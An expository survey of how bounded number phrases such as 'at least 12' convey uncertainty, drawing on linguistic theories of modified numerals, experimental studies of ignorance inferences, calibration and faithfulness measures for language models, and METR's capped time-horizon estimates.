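# How language models express bounded uncertainty about counts and quantities

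## What a bounded number says and why a speaker might use one

A bounded claim states one or both limits of a quantity without giving its value, such as "at least 12" or "between 12 and 18". People often make such claims, and so do language models. Linguists study these phrases as modified numerals, which are number words combined with an expression that changes their meaning, such as "at least four", "more than three" or "about ten". AI researchers study whether a model's wording shows when it is unsure of a fact. Few have looked at "at least" directly, so much of the evidence about models concerns related wording.

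Suppose a user gives an assistant a 60-page document and asks how many errors it contains. The assistant has found 12 errors in the first 40 pages it read and has not opened the other 20. If all 12 errors are genuine, the document contains at least 12, but the assistant has seen nothing that sets an upper limit.

### Seven answers to one question

| Answer | What the speaker commits to | True totals that make it false |
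|---|---|---|
| "12" | The total is 12 | On the usual reading, every total except 12 |
| "At least 12" | The total is 12 or higher | 11 or fewer |
| "More than 10" | The total is 11 or higher | 10 or fewer |
| "About 12" | The total is near 12 | Totals far from 12, with no agreed cut-off |
| "12 to 18" | The total lies within both limits | 11 or fewer, 19 or more |
| "Probably 12" | 12 is the likely total | No single total; 17 would show that the guess missed, but the speaker left room for that |
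| "I don't know" | The speaker lacks the answer | None |

Twelve errors in 40 pages is 0.3 per page. At that rate, the unread 20 pages would contain six more, for a total of 18. If errors also occur independently (the Poisson distribution, the standard model for scattered events), the chance that the last 20 pages contain none is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. The plain answer "12" is therefore almost certainly false, and "probably 12" gets the odds badly wrong. "About 12" includes 10 and 11, which the assistant has already ruled out, and draws attention away from 18.

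Under the same assumptions, the total exceeds 18 about 39% of the time, so "12 to 18" is less careful than it looks. The speaker has used the middle of the estimate as the top of the range. "12 to 21" would hold about 92% of the time. Even in that range, the lower end rests on errors that the assistant saw, while the upper end rests on a guess that the unread pages resemble the rest. That guess would be wrong if the unread pages turned out to be a badly typed bibliography.

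An assistant that has found 12 errors can say "at least 12" without such a guess. "More than 10" also avoids the guess, but for whole numbers it means "at least 11", which is less informative than what the assistant knows. "More than 12" would claim one more error than the evidence supports. The drawback of a lower bound (a value that the quantity is said not to fall below) is that it sets no upper limit, so "at least 12" is true whether there are 13 errors or 300. "I don't know" is honest about the total but leaves out the 12 errors already found.

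The assistant could also say that it found 12 errors in the first 40 pages and has not read the rest. This gives an exact count for part of the document and lets the user do the arithmetic above, which "at least 12" alone would not allow.

All of this assumed that the 12 errors were genuine. A lower bound protects the speaker against missing items, but not against counting too many. "At least 12" stays true if the assistant overlooked some errors in the 40 pages. But if three of the 12 turn out to be correct spellings and the rest of the document has no errors, the total is nine and the bound is false.

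### Doubt about the number and doubt about the claim

An assistant that suspects a few false alarms might say "probably at least 12". "At least" allows the count to be higher than 12, while "probably" applies to the whole claim, so the count could also be lower.

According to the survey *Hedging*, Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another, made a similar distinction in 1982. They separated approximators, which change what would make a sentence true ("His feet were sort of blue"), from shields, which lower the speaker's commitment without changing the content ("I think his feet were blue"). By that test, "at least" and "about" are approximators, while "probably" and "I think" are shields.

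Skelton objected in 1988 that the division holds up only in the abstract and describes sentences on a page better than language in use, and the survey supports his view. He has a point about conversation, where a listener may hear "about 12" and "I think 12" as much the same warning. But the division is useful for checking answers. The true total is enough to check "12 to 18", while judging "probably" requires many such answers and a record of how often they were right.

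### Literal meaning and implicature

The table gives literal or nearly literal meanings. Speakers also convey things they do not literally say, which the philosopher Paul Grice named implicatures in 1975. In his account, people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by saying as much as the purpose requires and nothing they lack evidence for. A listener can therefore draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of wording. For example, "Some of the pages have errors" is literally true if every page has one, but most listeners will conclude that some pages are clean.

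An implicature can be recognized by whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "Some of the pages have errors, in fact all of them do" is odd but consistent, so "not all" is only an implicature of "some". "At least 12, possibly fewer" contradicts itself because the lower bound is part of the literal content.

When an assistant says "at least 12", this literally means only that the total is 12 or higher. The user will probably also conclude that the assistant doesn't know the exact total, since otherwise it could have given it. Linguists call this conclusion the ignorance inference and disagree about how listeners arrive at it. It is separate from the literal meaning, because the assistant can cancel it without contradicting itself, as in "At least 12. I have the exact figure if you need it."

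A bare number such as "12" is harder to analyze. "12, possibly more" sounds acceptable, which suggests that "12" literally means something closer to "12 or more" and that the reading "exactly 12" is an implicature. Some linguists accept this analysis, while others treat "exactly" as part of the literal meaning. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because someone who asks for a total and gets "12" will record 12 as the total.

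### Why the speaker may not have the exact figure

A speaker can lack a total for quite different reasons:

- Inspection was incomplete. The assistant has read 40 pages of 60.
- Nobody counted. An editor leafs through a marked-up draft and sees well over a hundred corrections, without adding them up.
- Memory is unreliable. A proofreader who finished the job last month recalls a dozen errors or so.
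- The total is still changing. The document's authors are adding a chapter while the assistant reads.
- The instrument has a ceiling. A measuring method stops giving usable readings above some value, and the thing being measured is near or beyond it.

How far anyone should trust a lower bound depends on why the speaker gave one. If the speaker hasn't read every page, "at least 12" errors remains true, because unread pages can only add errors. If the document is still changing, the bound holds while the writers only add text, but it can quickly become false once they start correcting errors. If the speaker's memory is unreliable, the 12 itself may be wrong, so "probably at least 12" is the better wording.

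AI research has a well-documented example of the ceiling. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon." *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff establish how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

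In May 2026, METR published an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were 16 hours or longer. METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it cannot, so when a model solves some of the hardest ones, METR has few tasks left for setting an upper limit, as Lee (2026) explained a month earlier in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee was writing about another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

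METR's "at least" is weaker than the assistant's. If the assistant has found twelve genuine errors, the total must be twelve or more. METR's true figure could be below 16 hours, because the interval extends down to 8.5. Sixteen hours is roughly the point beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. A reader can't tell from the words "at least" that it isn't a strict minimum.

A bound of this sort also becomes outdated as the measuring instrument changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

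### Bounds from speakers who do know

Speakers often give a bound because they don't know the exact figure, but they may also give one when they do. Suppose the assistant has read all 60 pages and found 14 errors, and the user wants to know whether the document exceeds a publisher's limit of ten. "Yes, more than 10" is a complete answer. The exact total is unnecessary because the question under discussion, meaning the question, spoken or understood, that an utterance is taken to answer, is only whether the document exceeds the limit.

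Speakers also use bounds for social reasons. The survey *Hedging* reports that writers on hedging most often mention politeness, and it adds self-protection as another motive. Someone who fears being proved wrong can be imprecise and later call the claim an approximation. The editor who tells a colleague there are "at least a hundred corrections" may be softening bad news or hiding that they only looked quickly. A bound is therefore fairly weak evidence that the speaker lacks the exact number until one knows what the listener asked and what the speaker had to lose.

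### How a language model comes to write "12" or "at least 12"

It is unclear whether any of these motives applies to a language model, because of how it produces text. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question. To remove the randomness, researchers take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

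The reply to the question about errors might begin with "12", "At" or "I". This opening largely determines the form of the answer. After "At", for example, the word "least" becomes very likely. The probability of starting with "12" therefore depends both on how strongly the model favours that number and on how strongly it favours answering with a bare number. A model could put most of its probability on "12" mainly because it usually gives short, exact replies.

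Those habits come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the replies developers want. If those replies give exact totals, exact totals become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The result depends on how answers are scored, and a scorer can give a true lower bound full credit, partial credit or none.

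### Calibration and intrinsic confidence

One of the two main ways researchers evaluate a model's expressed confidence is to compare it with the facts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are true. For example, of 100 answers that an assistant gives with 70% confidence, 70 should be correct. For ranges, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies within the stated bounds.

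Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and a well-calibrated model may still not be very useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Bounds can be uninformative in a similar way. If an assistant answered "at least 1" about every document known to have errors, it would always be correct but would tell the reader nothing new.

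The other comparison is with the model itself. Intrinsic confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer, estimated from its token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use repeated samples. They take the model's answer A, put the same question to the model another 20 times, and have a second model judge which of the new answers contradict A:

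confidence in A = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / (answers sampled)

Suppose the model replies 20 more times about the document, giving 12 nine times, 15 five times, 18 four times and 10 twice. Eleven replies contradict "12", so the confidence in that answer is 0.45. Only two of the same replies contradict the weaker claim "at least 12", so the confidence in it is 0.9. Wording is faithful when the confidence it expresses matches the model's intrinsic confidence, so an unhedged "at least 12" would be faithful here, while an unhedged "12" would not.

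The scoring rule counts a sampled bound as full agreement with any answer it doesn't contradict. A sampled "at least 12" therefore counts as full agreement with an answer of "15", although it hardly supports 15. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes a variant in which the judge can also mark a sampled response as not applicable, which counts as half agreement.

Neither version measures whether the model is right. If the true total is 17 and all 20 samples give 12, the intrinsic confidence in "12" is 1, and an unhedged "12" counts as faithful even though it is false. This could realistically happen to the assistant with 20 unread pages, because it has only one tally and may repeat it on every run. Yona and colleagues designed their measure for facts that a model recalls, such as the year of Barack Obama's birth, where weak knowledge tends to produce conflicting answers. Unread pages need not produce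 any conflict, so a test of the assistant's count also has to compare its wording with how much of the document it read.

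## Linguistic theories of why "at least" suggests ignorance

For whole numbers, "at least five" and "more than four" are true in the same cases. But "A hexagon has more than four sides" is just unhelpful, while "A hexagon has at least five sides" sounds as if the speaker doesn't know how many sides a hexagon has. Westera and Brasoveanu (2014), in *Ignorance in context*, use this pair to illustrate a contrast that Nouwen (2010), in *Two kinds of modified numerals*, described with slightly different numbers. The same contrast appears with upper limits. Nouwen accepts "A hexagon has fewer than 11 sides" but finds "A hexagon has at most 10 sides" unacceptable or even false.

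The two phrases allow the same totals, so something else must explain the difference between them. Some linguists attribute it to the meaning of "at least", and others to the listener's reasoning about why the speaker chose those words.

### Which phrases behave like "at least"

Nouwen argues that "more than" and "fewer than" compare a definite amount with another number. Someone who knows their laptop has 1GB of memory can tell a friend whose laptop has 2GB, "Mine has less than 2GB." But "I know exactly how much memory my laptop has, and it is at most 2GB" sounds wrong. In Nouwen's analysis, "at least", "at most", "up to" and "minimally" need a range of values to limit. "Computers of this kind have at least 512MB" is fine because their memory varies. When the sentence is about a single laptop, the only range available is the set of amounts the speaker considers possible.

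"At least" can suggest that a speaker is unsure of the exact number where "more than" does not. Kennedy (2015), in *A “de-Fregean” semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals*, imagines a flight attendant who announces, "This airplane has at least six emergency exits." An attentive passenger would be alarmed, because the attendant seems not to know how many exits there are. "More than six emergency exits" might seem an odd thing to mention, but it would give no reason to doubt that the attendant knows the aircraft.

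Kennedy groups "between" with "more than", and "up to" with "at least". If that is right, the wording of "between 12 and 18 errors" does not itself suggest that the speaker doesn't know the total, even though it gives two limits instead of an exact number.

### Deriving the inference from what the speaker left unsaid

The most widely used explanation goes back to Daniel Büring, who proposed in 2008 that "at least two" amounts to "exactly two or more than two". Schwarz (2016), in *At least and ignorance*, sets out the reasoning for the sentence "At least two apples fell":

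1. The speaker is honest, so the speaker is certain that two or more apples fell.
2. "Exactly two apples fell" and "more than two apples fell" would each have been more informative.
3. A cooperative speaker who was certain of either would have said it. The speaker is therefore certain of neither.
4. One of them must be true. If the speaker isn't certain that it was exactly two, then more than two is still possible. If the speaker isn't certain that it was more than two, then exactly two is still possible.

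With K for "the speaker is certain that", the last step is:

K(n ≥ 2) and not K(n = 2), so the speaker considers n > 2 possible

K(n ≥ 2) and not K(n > 2), so the speaker considers n = 2 possible

Linguists call this a quantity-based account because it relies on Grice's expectation that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs. It also explains why listeners who hear "at least two" infer only that the speaker doesn't know whether "exactly two" or "more than two" is true. With "some", listeners go further and conclude that "all" is false. They can't conclude that "exactly two" and "more than two" are both false, because that would make the speaker's own statement false.

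On the quantity-based account, a speaker who says "at least two" must not know the exact number and must consider it possible that the number is two. Schwarz uses this to argue against a rival proposal by Coppock and Brochhagen, who hold that a speaker should draw attention to several possibilities only when unsure which of them is true. Under their rule, someone who is certain that three or more apples fell, but doesn't know how many, could say "at least two". Schwarz judges that use inappropriate, and the quantity-based account rules it out.

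Schwarz concedes that Büring didn't explain why listeners should treat "at least two" as if it contained an "or". Later versions drop the hidden "or" and specify which other expressions listeners compare with the one the speaker used. In Kennedy's version, listeners compare "at least six" with "six", which Kennedy takes to mean "exactly six", and with "more than six". Both alternatives are more informative than "at least six", so listeners can infer that a speaker who uses it doesn't know which of them is true.

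By contrast, a listener who hears "more than six" draws no conclusion about ignorance, because neither "six" nor "at least six" is a stronger alternative. "Six" contradicts "more than six", and "at least six" is weaker. This explanation works only if the listener compares just those expressions that contain the same number. "More than seven" is stronger than "more than six", so a listener who considered it could infer ignorance by the same reasoning as before.

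### Possibility as part of the word's meaning

In 2007, Bart Geurts and Rick Nouwen proposed that "at least five" means something like "certainly five, and possibly more". In their account, "more than four" only compares numbers, so the two phrases differ in meaning.

Geurts and Nouwen's proposal makes the truth of an "at least" claim depend partly on what the speaker considers possible. Suppose a proofreader knows that a document has exactly 12 errors and says it has "at least 12". The claim is arithmetically true, but it is false on their proposal because the proofreader doesn't consider a higher total possible. If they are right, nobody could check such a claim against the document alone.

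The proposal also doesn't explain ignorance by itself. Westera and Brasoveanu point out that, on this proposal, "at least five" would still be true if the speaker knew there were exactly six, since someone certain of six also considers more than five possible. To conclude that the speaker is ignorant, the listener must also infer "not certainly more" from "possibly more", and that inference looks like an ordinary implicature.

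Nouwen's 2010 account still includes possibility in the meaning of the sentence, but not in the meaning of "at least" itself. "At least" marks the minimum of a range, and where the sentence provides no range, speakers add a silent "might" that creates one. Kennedy objects that an explicit "might" has a different effect. "Chicago might have at least 200 neighborhoods" leaves open that the city has fewer, whereas "Chicago has at least 200 neighborhoods" does not. Nouwen's analysis also wrongly implies that the rule "You are required to register for at least three classes" requires exactly three, a problem he acknowledged.

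### The question the listener has in mind

Westera and Brasoveanu think that explaining why "at least" suggests ignorance requires neither a special meaning nor a special set of alternatives. If A asks exactly how many students took a course and B answers "at least ten" or "more than ten", B hasn't given the number A wanted, so A will conclude that B doesn't know it. If A only asks whether at least ten students took the course, the same answer is complete, and A can't tell from it what else B knows. On this account, the suggestion of ignorance depends on the question under discussion, and "more than" suggests ignorance just as readily as "at least" when someone has asked for an exact figure.

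To explain the hexagon example, Westera and Brasoveanu propose that when nobody has asked a question, readers guess one that people typically answer with the phrase used. "At least five" mentions five and leaves it possible, which makes sense if five could be the answer, whereas "more than four" mentions four only to exclude it. Readers therefore more often assume that the question asks for an exact number when they see "at least" than when they see "more than".

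They checked this assumption in a 450-million-word corpus of American English by counting how often each phrase occurred with the numbers 1 to 100. They took round numbers as a sign that an approximate answer was good enough. Multiples of five were more common after both phrases than among bare numbers, but the effect was much larger for "more than". Their coefficients correspond to a factor of about nine for "more than" and three for "at least", though the latter was only borderline significant. The counts fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence, because a round number is only a rough guide to what question somebody was answering.

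### Not knowing and not saying

In *Obligatory irrelevance and the computation of ignorance inferences*, Buccola and Haida (2017) argue that "more than" cannot imply ignorance by itself, even in reply to "how many". In their example, if Ann's roommate says that Ann owns at least two dogs, the listener assumes the roommate doesn't know the exact number and can naturally reply, "How do you not know? You're her roommate!" If the roommate says that Ann owns more than two dogs, the answer seems evasive, and the natural complaint is "Why won't you say exactly how many?"

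Buccola and Haida (2020), in *How obligatory irrelevance, symmetric alternatives, and dense scales conspire*, assume that if it matters whether something is true, it also matters whether the speaker believes it. A cooperative speaker therefore has to make clear, for every relevant possibility, whether they think it true, think it false or don't know. "Bella weighs at least 8 kg", said of a dog, can meet this requirement because "exactly 8" and "more than 8" cover every case the sentence allows, and the derivation above shows that the speaker is unsure about both.

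"Bella weighs more than 8 kg" doesn't show whether the speaker is unsure about stronger claims such as "exactly 9" and "more than 9" or knows they are false. A speaker who knows that Bella weighs 8.5 kg, for example, would be certain that both are false. The sentence therefore can't meet the requirement to show what the speaker knows about each relevant claim, and Buccola and Haida conclude that anyone who says "more than 8 kg" is treating the stronger claims as irrelevant. If the listener had asked for Bella's weight, that amounts to dodging the question, which a speaker might do because they don't know the answer or for some other reason.

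The argument has a problem with counts because no whole number lies between two and three. "Exactly three dogs" and "more than three dogs" therefore cover every case in which Ann owns more than two. The derivation would then predict that "more than two dogs" suggests ignorance, the result Buccola and Haida want to avoid. They appeal to a hypothesis that grammar treats every scale, even the one for counting dogs, as if it had values between any two points. Counts of errors in a document would need the same assumption, so the theory is least convincing for the kind of number an assistant reports most often.

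The accounts make these predictions for someone who has asked how many errors a document contains:

| Account | "At least 12" | "More than 11" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity-based | The speaker considers both 12 and a higher total possible | The wording implies nothing about ignorance |
| Possibility in the word's meaning | The speaker considers a total above 12 possible | The wording implies nothing about ignorance |
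| Question under discussion | The speaker lacks the total | The speaker lacks the total |
| Relevance | The speaker considers both 12 and a higher total possible | The speaker is leaving out the total, perhaps from ignorance |

Most of the evidence so far consists of linguists' judgments about invented sentences, and some of those judgments depend on tone of voice. Buccola and Haida acknowledge that "more than two dogs" can convey ignorance with the right intonation, which readers can't hear in typed text. Linguists are also still debating what "at least" means, and *At (the (very)) least in English* (van der Auwera, 2026) critically reviews their claims.

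### Speakers who know the number and still give a bound

Rules show most clearly that "at least" doesn't always suggest ignorance. A university administrator who says "You must take at least three classes" may know the regulations perfectly. The quantity-based account can explain this because the stronger claims are now "you must take exactly three" and "you must take more than three". Both can be false together, since a student who may choose three or four classes is under neither obligation. The listener can therefore conclude that the administrator knows both are false, so three classes are enough and more are allowed.

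The suggestion of ignorance can return, however. *At least ignorance inferences come at a processing cost* (Alexandropoulou, Dotlačil and Nouwen, 2016) gives the example "The presentation has to be at least 40 slides long." This usually means that the minimum is 40, but from a student who half remembers the instructions, it can mean that the minimum is 40 or possibly higher, so the listener has to judge whether the speaker is in a position to know the rule.

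Questions about thresholds are less straightforward. Suppose a brand of dog food is suitable only for dogs under 8 kg, and someone asks whether it is suitable for Bella. "She weighs at least 8 kg" fully answers the question, so it should not suggest ignorance if that depends only on the question. Buccola and Haida report that it still does, citing experiments by Cremers and colleagues. It no longer suggests ignorance if the question is "Does Bella weigh at least 8 kg?", because the answer repeats the question's wording. If the food is instead for dogs of up to 8 kg, "She weighs more than 8 kg" answers the question of suitability without suggesting ignorance.

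This is a problem for an account that relies only on the question. It also gives a speaker with a complete count a reason to prefer "more than". When the question is whether a document exceeds a limit of ten errors, "at least 11" and "more than 10" are equally true, but "at least 11" might suggest that the count was incomplete.

People also use bounds to avoid giving an exact number. In Buccola and Haida's example, someone who is asked their age replies, "I'm more than 40." Listeners assume that adults know how old they are, so they take the reply as a polite refusal to give an exact age. "I'm at least 40" sounds odd because it suggests that the speaker doesn't know their own age.

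### A program that knows the distance and rounds it

Rounding for convenience is another reason. *Giving the wrong impression* (Hesse and Benz, KONVENS 2018) presents a program that rounds distances while playing an estate agent answering questions about houses. Its database holds the exact distance to every bus stop and subway station. When a client asks whether there is a subway station nearby, the program chooses whether to give a distance, how coarsely to round it, and whether to write "more than" or "less than", but it doesn't use "at least".

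The model estimates how useful it would be to mention a given feature a in reply to a question q. The client may have any of several requirements r behind the question, such as a short commute. Up to a scaling factor:

usefulness of a = Σ [benefit of a for r × probability of r given q] − cost of considering a

The sum runs over the possible requirements. In the paper's example, the benefit of a station falls with distance as 1 / (1 + distance). Two cut-offs on usefulness divide the area around the house into an inner zone, an outer zone and everything beyond. For a station in the inner zone, the program can round the distance up and write "less than", which makes the station sound close. For a station in the outer zone with no better alternative, it rounds down and writes "more than", which makes the station sound far. Beyond the outer zone, it suggests other transport or reports that no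 station is nearby.

Hesse and Benz use a bus stop 276 metres away to show how the program chooses how much to round. Their earlier experiments suggest that readers place the true value about 10 below the number after "less than". "Less than 290" would therefore lead readers to expect 280 metres, and "less than 300" to expect 290. The first estimate is closer to the true distance, but people use steps of 100 as reference points two or three times as often as steps of 10. The program writes "less than 300" because the number is easier to handle, even though the phrase is less accurate.

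To test it, they asked participants to help a friend choose among five houses, two of which had identical database entries. For one of these two, the program described the subway as "more than 1 mile away". For the other, it gave the exact distance, which was 1.2 miles for some participants and 1.7 for the rest. Most of the 76 participants in the analysis preferred the house with the vague description (21 of 37 when the exact distance was 1.2 miles, and 27 of 39 when it was 1.7). Only 10 and 7, respectively, chose the house with the exact distance.

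The 48 who had chosen the house with the vague description then learned the true distance and rated the wording from −3 (misleading) to +3 (appropriate). The average rating was about 1.2 when the station was 1.2 miles away and about −0.4 when it was 1.7 miles away. Hesse and Benz infer that people take "more than 1 mile" to mean something between 1.0 and 1.2 miles.

The exact range is uncertain because the study had no comparison group that saw the same wording for both houses, so some of the preference could have had another cause. The ratings are more informative. Participants were on average slightly inclined to call "more than 1 mile" misleading for a distance of 1.7 miles, although it is literally true. The ratings also show a problem that has little to do with ignorance, which is that readers could not tell from the wording that the database contained the answer.

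### The assistant with 20 unread pages

The quantity-based account describes the situation of the assistant that has read 40 of 60 pages and found 12 errors. It answers "at least 12" when the user asks for the total. The user reasons that it would have said "exactly 12" or "more than 12" if it had grounds for either, and concludes that both remain possible. That is correct if the 12 errors are genuine, because the unread pages may or may not contain more.

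"At least 10" would also be true but less suitable, because by the same reasoning the user would conclude that the total might be 10, which the assistant's findings rule out. "More than 11" allows the same totals as "at least 12" but is riskier, since on Buccola and Haida's account the user may wonder why the assistant won't give the number.

The derivation uses only the categories "certain" and "possible", so a total of 12 counts as possible even though the error rate on the first 40 pages makes it very unlikely. "At least" also doesn't indicate whether the speaker is unsure because 20 pages are unread or for another reason, such as a poor memory.

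A follow-up can remove the suggestion of ignorance, though some work better than others. The user inferred ignorance by assuming that the assistant would give a more informative answer if it could. If the assistant has now read everything and adds, "I have the exact figure if you need it", the user no longer has reason to make that assumption or to infer ignorance from it.

Saying "At least 12. Fourteen, to be precise" is much more awkward than saying "at least 12" and offering the exact figure. Alexandropoulou and colleagues mark a similar pair as doubtful ("At least 50 people came", followed by the exact figure of 53) and note that the inference that the speaker doesn't know the exact number is hard to cancel for something that is supposed to be an implicature. "More than 10. Fourteen, to be precise" causes no such trouble. One explanation is that a speaker who offers the exact figure could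 have held it back because the user might not need it, while a speaker who supplies it in the next sentence had no obvious reason to say "at least".

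## Experiments on whether people infer that the speaker does not know

Experimenters have tested these theories on ordinary speakers, and the results depend partly on what they measured. Acceptability ratings measure how well participants think a sentence fits a scene in which they can see what the speaker knows. Inference ratings measure what participants conclude about the speaker from the sentence and its context. Reading times measure how much effort participants spend on a sentence, but don't show what that effort was for.

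### Judging a speaker whose knowledge is visible

In *Ignorance implicatures of modified numerals*, Cremers, Coppock and colleagues (2021) used a card game to show participants what the speaker knew. Mary receives eight cards. She sees six at once and the last two one at a time. Her friend Sue, who can't see the cards, asks a question, and Mary answers. Participants looked at a picture of Mary's cards and rated her answer from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate).

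Sue asked Mary either how many face cards she had or whether she would win the round, which required six clubs. Mary answered with a bare number or with a number preceded by "at least" or "more than". In some pictures, one or two of her eight cards were still face down, so she knew only a minimum. In others, she could see all eight and held either the lowest number her answer allowed or one more.

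The researchers recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 46. The table shows how ratings changed when Mary could see all her cards, compared with when some were face down. The figures are sums of the paper's published coefficients. They are in normalized units, which adjust for how each participant used the scale, so they are not points on the 1 to 5 scale.

| Sue's question | Mary's answer | She holds the lowest number allowed | She holds one more |
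|---|---|---|---|
| "How many?" | "At least" | −1.20 | −0.90 |
| "How many?" | "More than" | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| "Will you win?" | "At least six" | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| "Will you win?" | "More than five" | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| "Will you win?" | "At least seven" | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| "Will you win?" | "More than six" | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Participants clearly disliked "at least" from a Mary who knew the number, above all when Sue had asked for it. When Sue only wanted to know whether Mary would win, most of the objection disappeared. "More than" was about as acceptable from a Mary who knew as from one who didn't. (The paper's text puts the drop for "at least" between 0.82 and 1.13 for every question, but 0.82 is the amount by which one of the yes-or-no questions reduced it.)

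Participants rated bare numbers highest when they were exact, lower when cards were still face down, and lower still when Mary held one card more than she had claimed. They still preferred that last answer to one that claimed two cards too many, so a bare number that is too low seems to be a milder fault than one that is too high.

In *An experimental investigation of ignorance inferences and authoritative interpretations of superlative modifiers*, McNabb and Penka (2014) measured how coherent people find a speaker who says "at least" despite knowing the exact number. In one of their stories, Eduard collects the eight balls left on a court and reports back. The 45 participants rated his coherence from −5 to +5. "I collected eight balls" averaged 4.75 and "at least eight" averaged 2.68, while contradictions averaged −3.75. If "at least eight" literally meant "certainly eight, and possibly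 more", as Geurts and Nouwen proposed, Eduard's report would be false, and participants should have rated it much lower.

The same experiment shows how much a bound helps a speaker who undercounts. When Eduard had eight balls, "at least seven" averaged 2.13, while plain "seven" averaged −1.55.

### Asking listeners what the speaker knows

A user who gets "at least 12" from an assistant can't see the items being counted. Westera and Brasoveanu put participants in a similar position with courtroom dialogues. A judge asks a witness about the diamonds under a bed, and she answers that she found "at most ten" or "less than ten" of them. The judge concludes that she doesn't know exactly how many she found, and participants rate from 1 to 5 how justified that conclusion is.

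Westera and Brasoveanu tested only upper limits because an earlier experiment had found a contrast between "at most" and "fewer than". If the wording mattered, a difference should appear there, and that would count against their theory. They varied the judge's question. For one group, with 34 students in the analysis, the judge asked "Did you find at most ten?", "What did you find?" or "How many did you find?" For another, with 48, the judge asked "approximately how many", "exactly how many", or whether the number was eight, nine, ten or eleven.

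Participants found the judge's conclusion better justified when the question called for a precise number. "Exactly how many" and the list of numbers produced stronger inferences than "approximately how many", and "what" and "how many" produced stronger ones than the yes-or-no question. The choice between "at most" and "less than" made a difference only after the plain "how many", where "at most" suggested ignorance more strongly. Westera and Brasoveanu suggest that a plain "how many" leaves open how precise the answer should be, so listeners use the wording to work it out. The evidence for this exception is weak, since the effect of wording did not vary significantly with the question (p = 0.26).

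The effects were also modest. Every average lay between 3 and 4, so participants tended to accept the judge's conclusion, even after a yes-or-no question, but never accepted it fully.

Cremers and colleagues objected that this design left out "at least" and "more than", and that the witness answered the yes-or-no question by repeating its words, which may have its own effects. They wrote 24 stories in which an investigator questions a cooperative witness. In one, the investigator asks whether a car had enough seat belts for its five passengers, and the witness can reply "at least five" without repeating the question. Participants then said whether they would conclude that the witness knew the exact number. The analysis covered 84 of the 95 people recruited.

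This time, "at least" and "at most" did not differ significantly from "more than" and "fewer than" in how much ignorance listeners attributed to the witness (estimated difference 0.06 normalized units, p = 0.23). Listeners attributed about 0.2 units less ignorance after a yes-or-no question, and more when the answer set an upper limit or contained a larger number.

A participant who doesn't conclude that the witness knows may have no opinion. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with 84 other participants and asked whether the witness was *unaware* of the precise number. People without an opinion should have given similar ratings to both questions. Instead, the baseline rating switched from −0.59 to +0.59, so participants were inferring that the witness didn't know. Again, ratings didn't differ between the two types of wording.

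### Why the task changes the result

The card game and the witness dialogues differed in many ways, including the setting and the numbers, so Cremers and colleagues kept the witness stories and changed the task. They told participants what the witness knew, for instance the exact number or only a range, and asked whether the answer was appropriate. The contrast reappeared among the 86 participants analysed. Exact knowledge made no difference to the ratings of "more than" and "fewer than", but it lowered the ratings of "at least" by about 0.2 normalized units and "at most" by about 0.9 (again adding up coefficients).

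The drop for "at least" was much smaller than the drop after "how many" questions in the card game. One likely reason is that the informed witness always knew of a number somewhat higher than the one in the answer. The ratings also average over both kinds of question.

Larger numbers had opposite effects in the two tasks. Listeners were more likely to infer ignorance from a bound when the number was large, but participants who could see that the witness knew the exact number were more forgiving of a bound when that number was large. Perhaps people expect others not to know large totals exactly, and don't much mind when someone who does know gives only a bound.

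Cremers and colleagues explain the effect of the task by the perspective it leads people to take. People who know what the witness knows can judge the answer as if they were choosing what to say, while people who hear only the answer must infer from it what the witness knows. The paper models both perspectives with Optimality Theory, in which possible answers compete under a ranked list of constraints. A speaker should above all say something true, then give whatever relevant information she has, and then avoid ambiguous wording unless every reading of it is true. Two equally ranked preferences come next, one for a number at the edge of what the speaker knows and one for a number that is round or already mentioned. A preference for simple wording ranks lowest.

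Suppose a speaker has found 12 errors and thinks there may be more. "At least 12" is better than "more than 11" because it mentions the lowest total she considers possible rather than one she has ruled out. If she knows that there are exactly 12, "12" is simpler and, in answer to a "how many" question, more informative. "At least" therefore suits only a speaker who is unsure of the total.

A listener could follow this reasoning and infer ignorance from "at least" every time. Cremers and colleagues propose that their participants instead took a shortcut, comparing the states of knowledge that would suit the answer without considering what else the speaker might have said. "More than 11" never names the limit of anyone's knowledge, so the preference for naming that limit can't help listeners decide, and they have only the answer's informativeness to go on. After "how many", a speaker who knew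 the total would be withholding information with either wording, so listeners infer ignorance from both. After a yes-or-no question, either wording can be a complete answer, so listeners rely on what they expected of the speaker.

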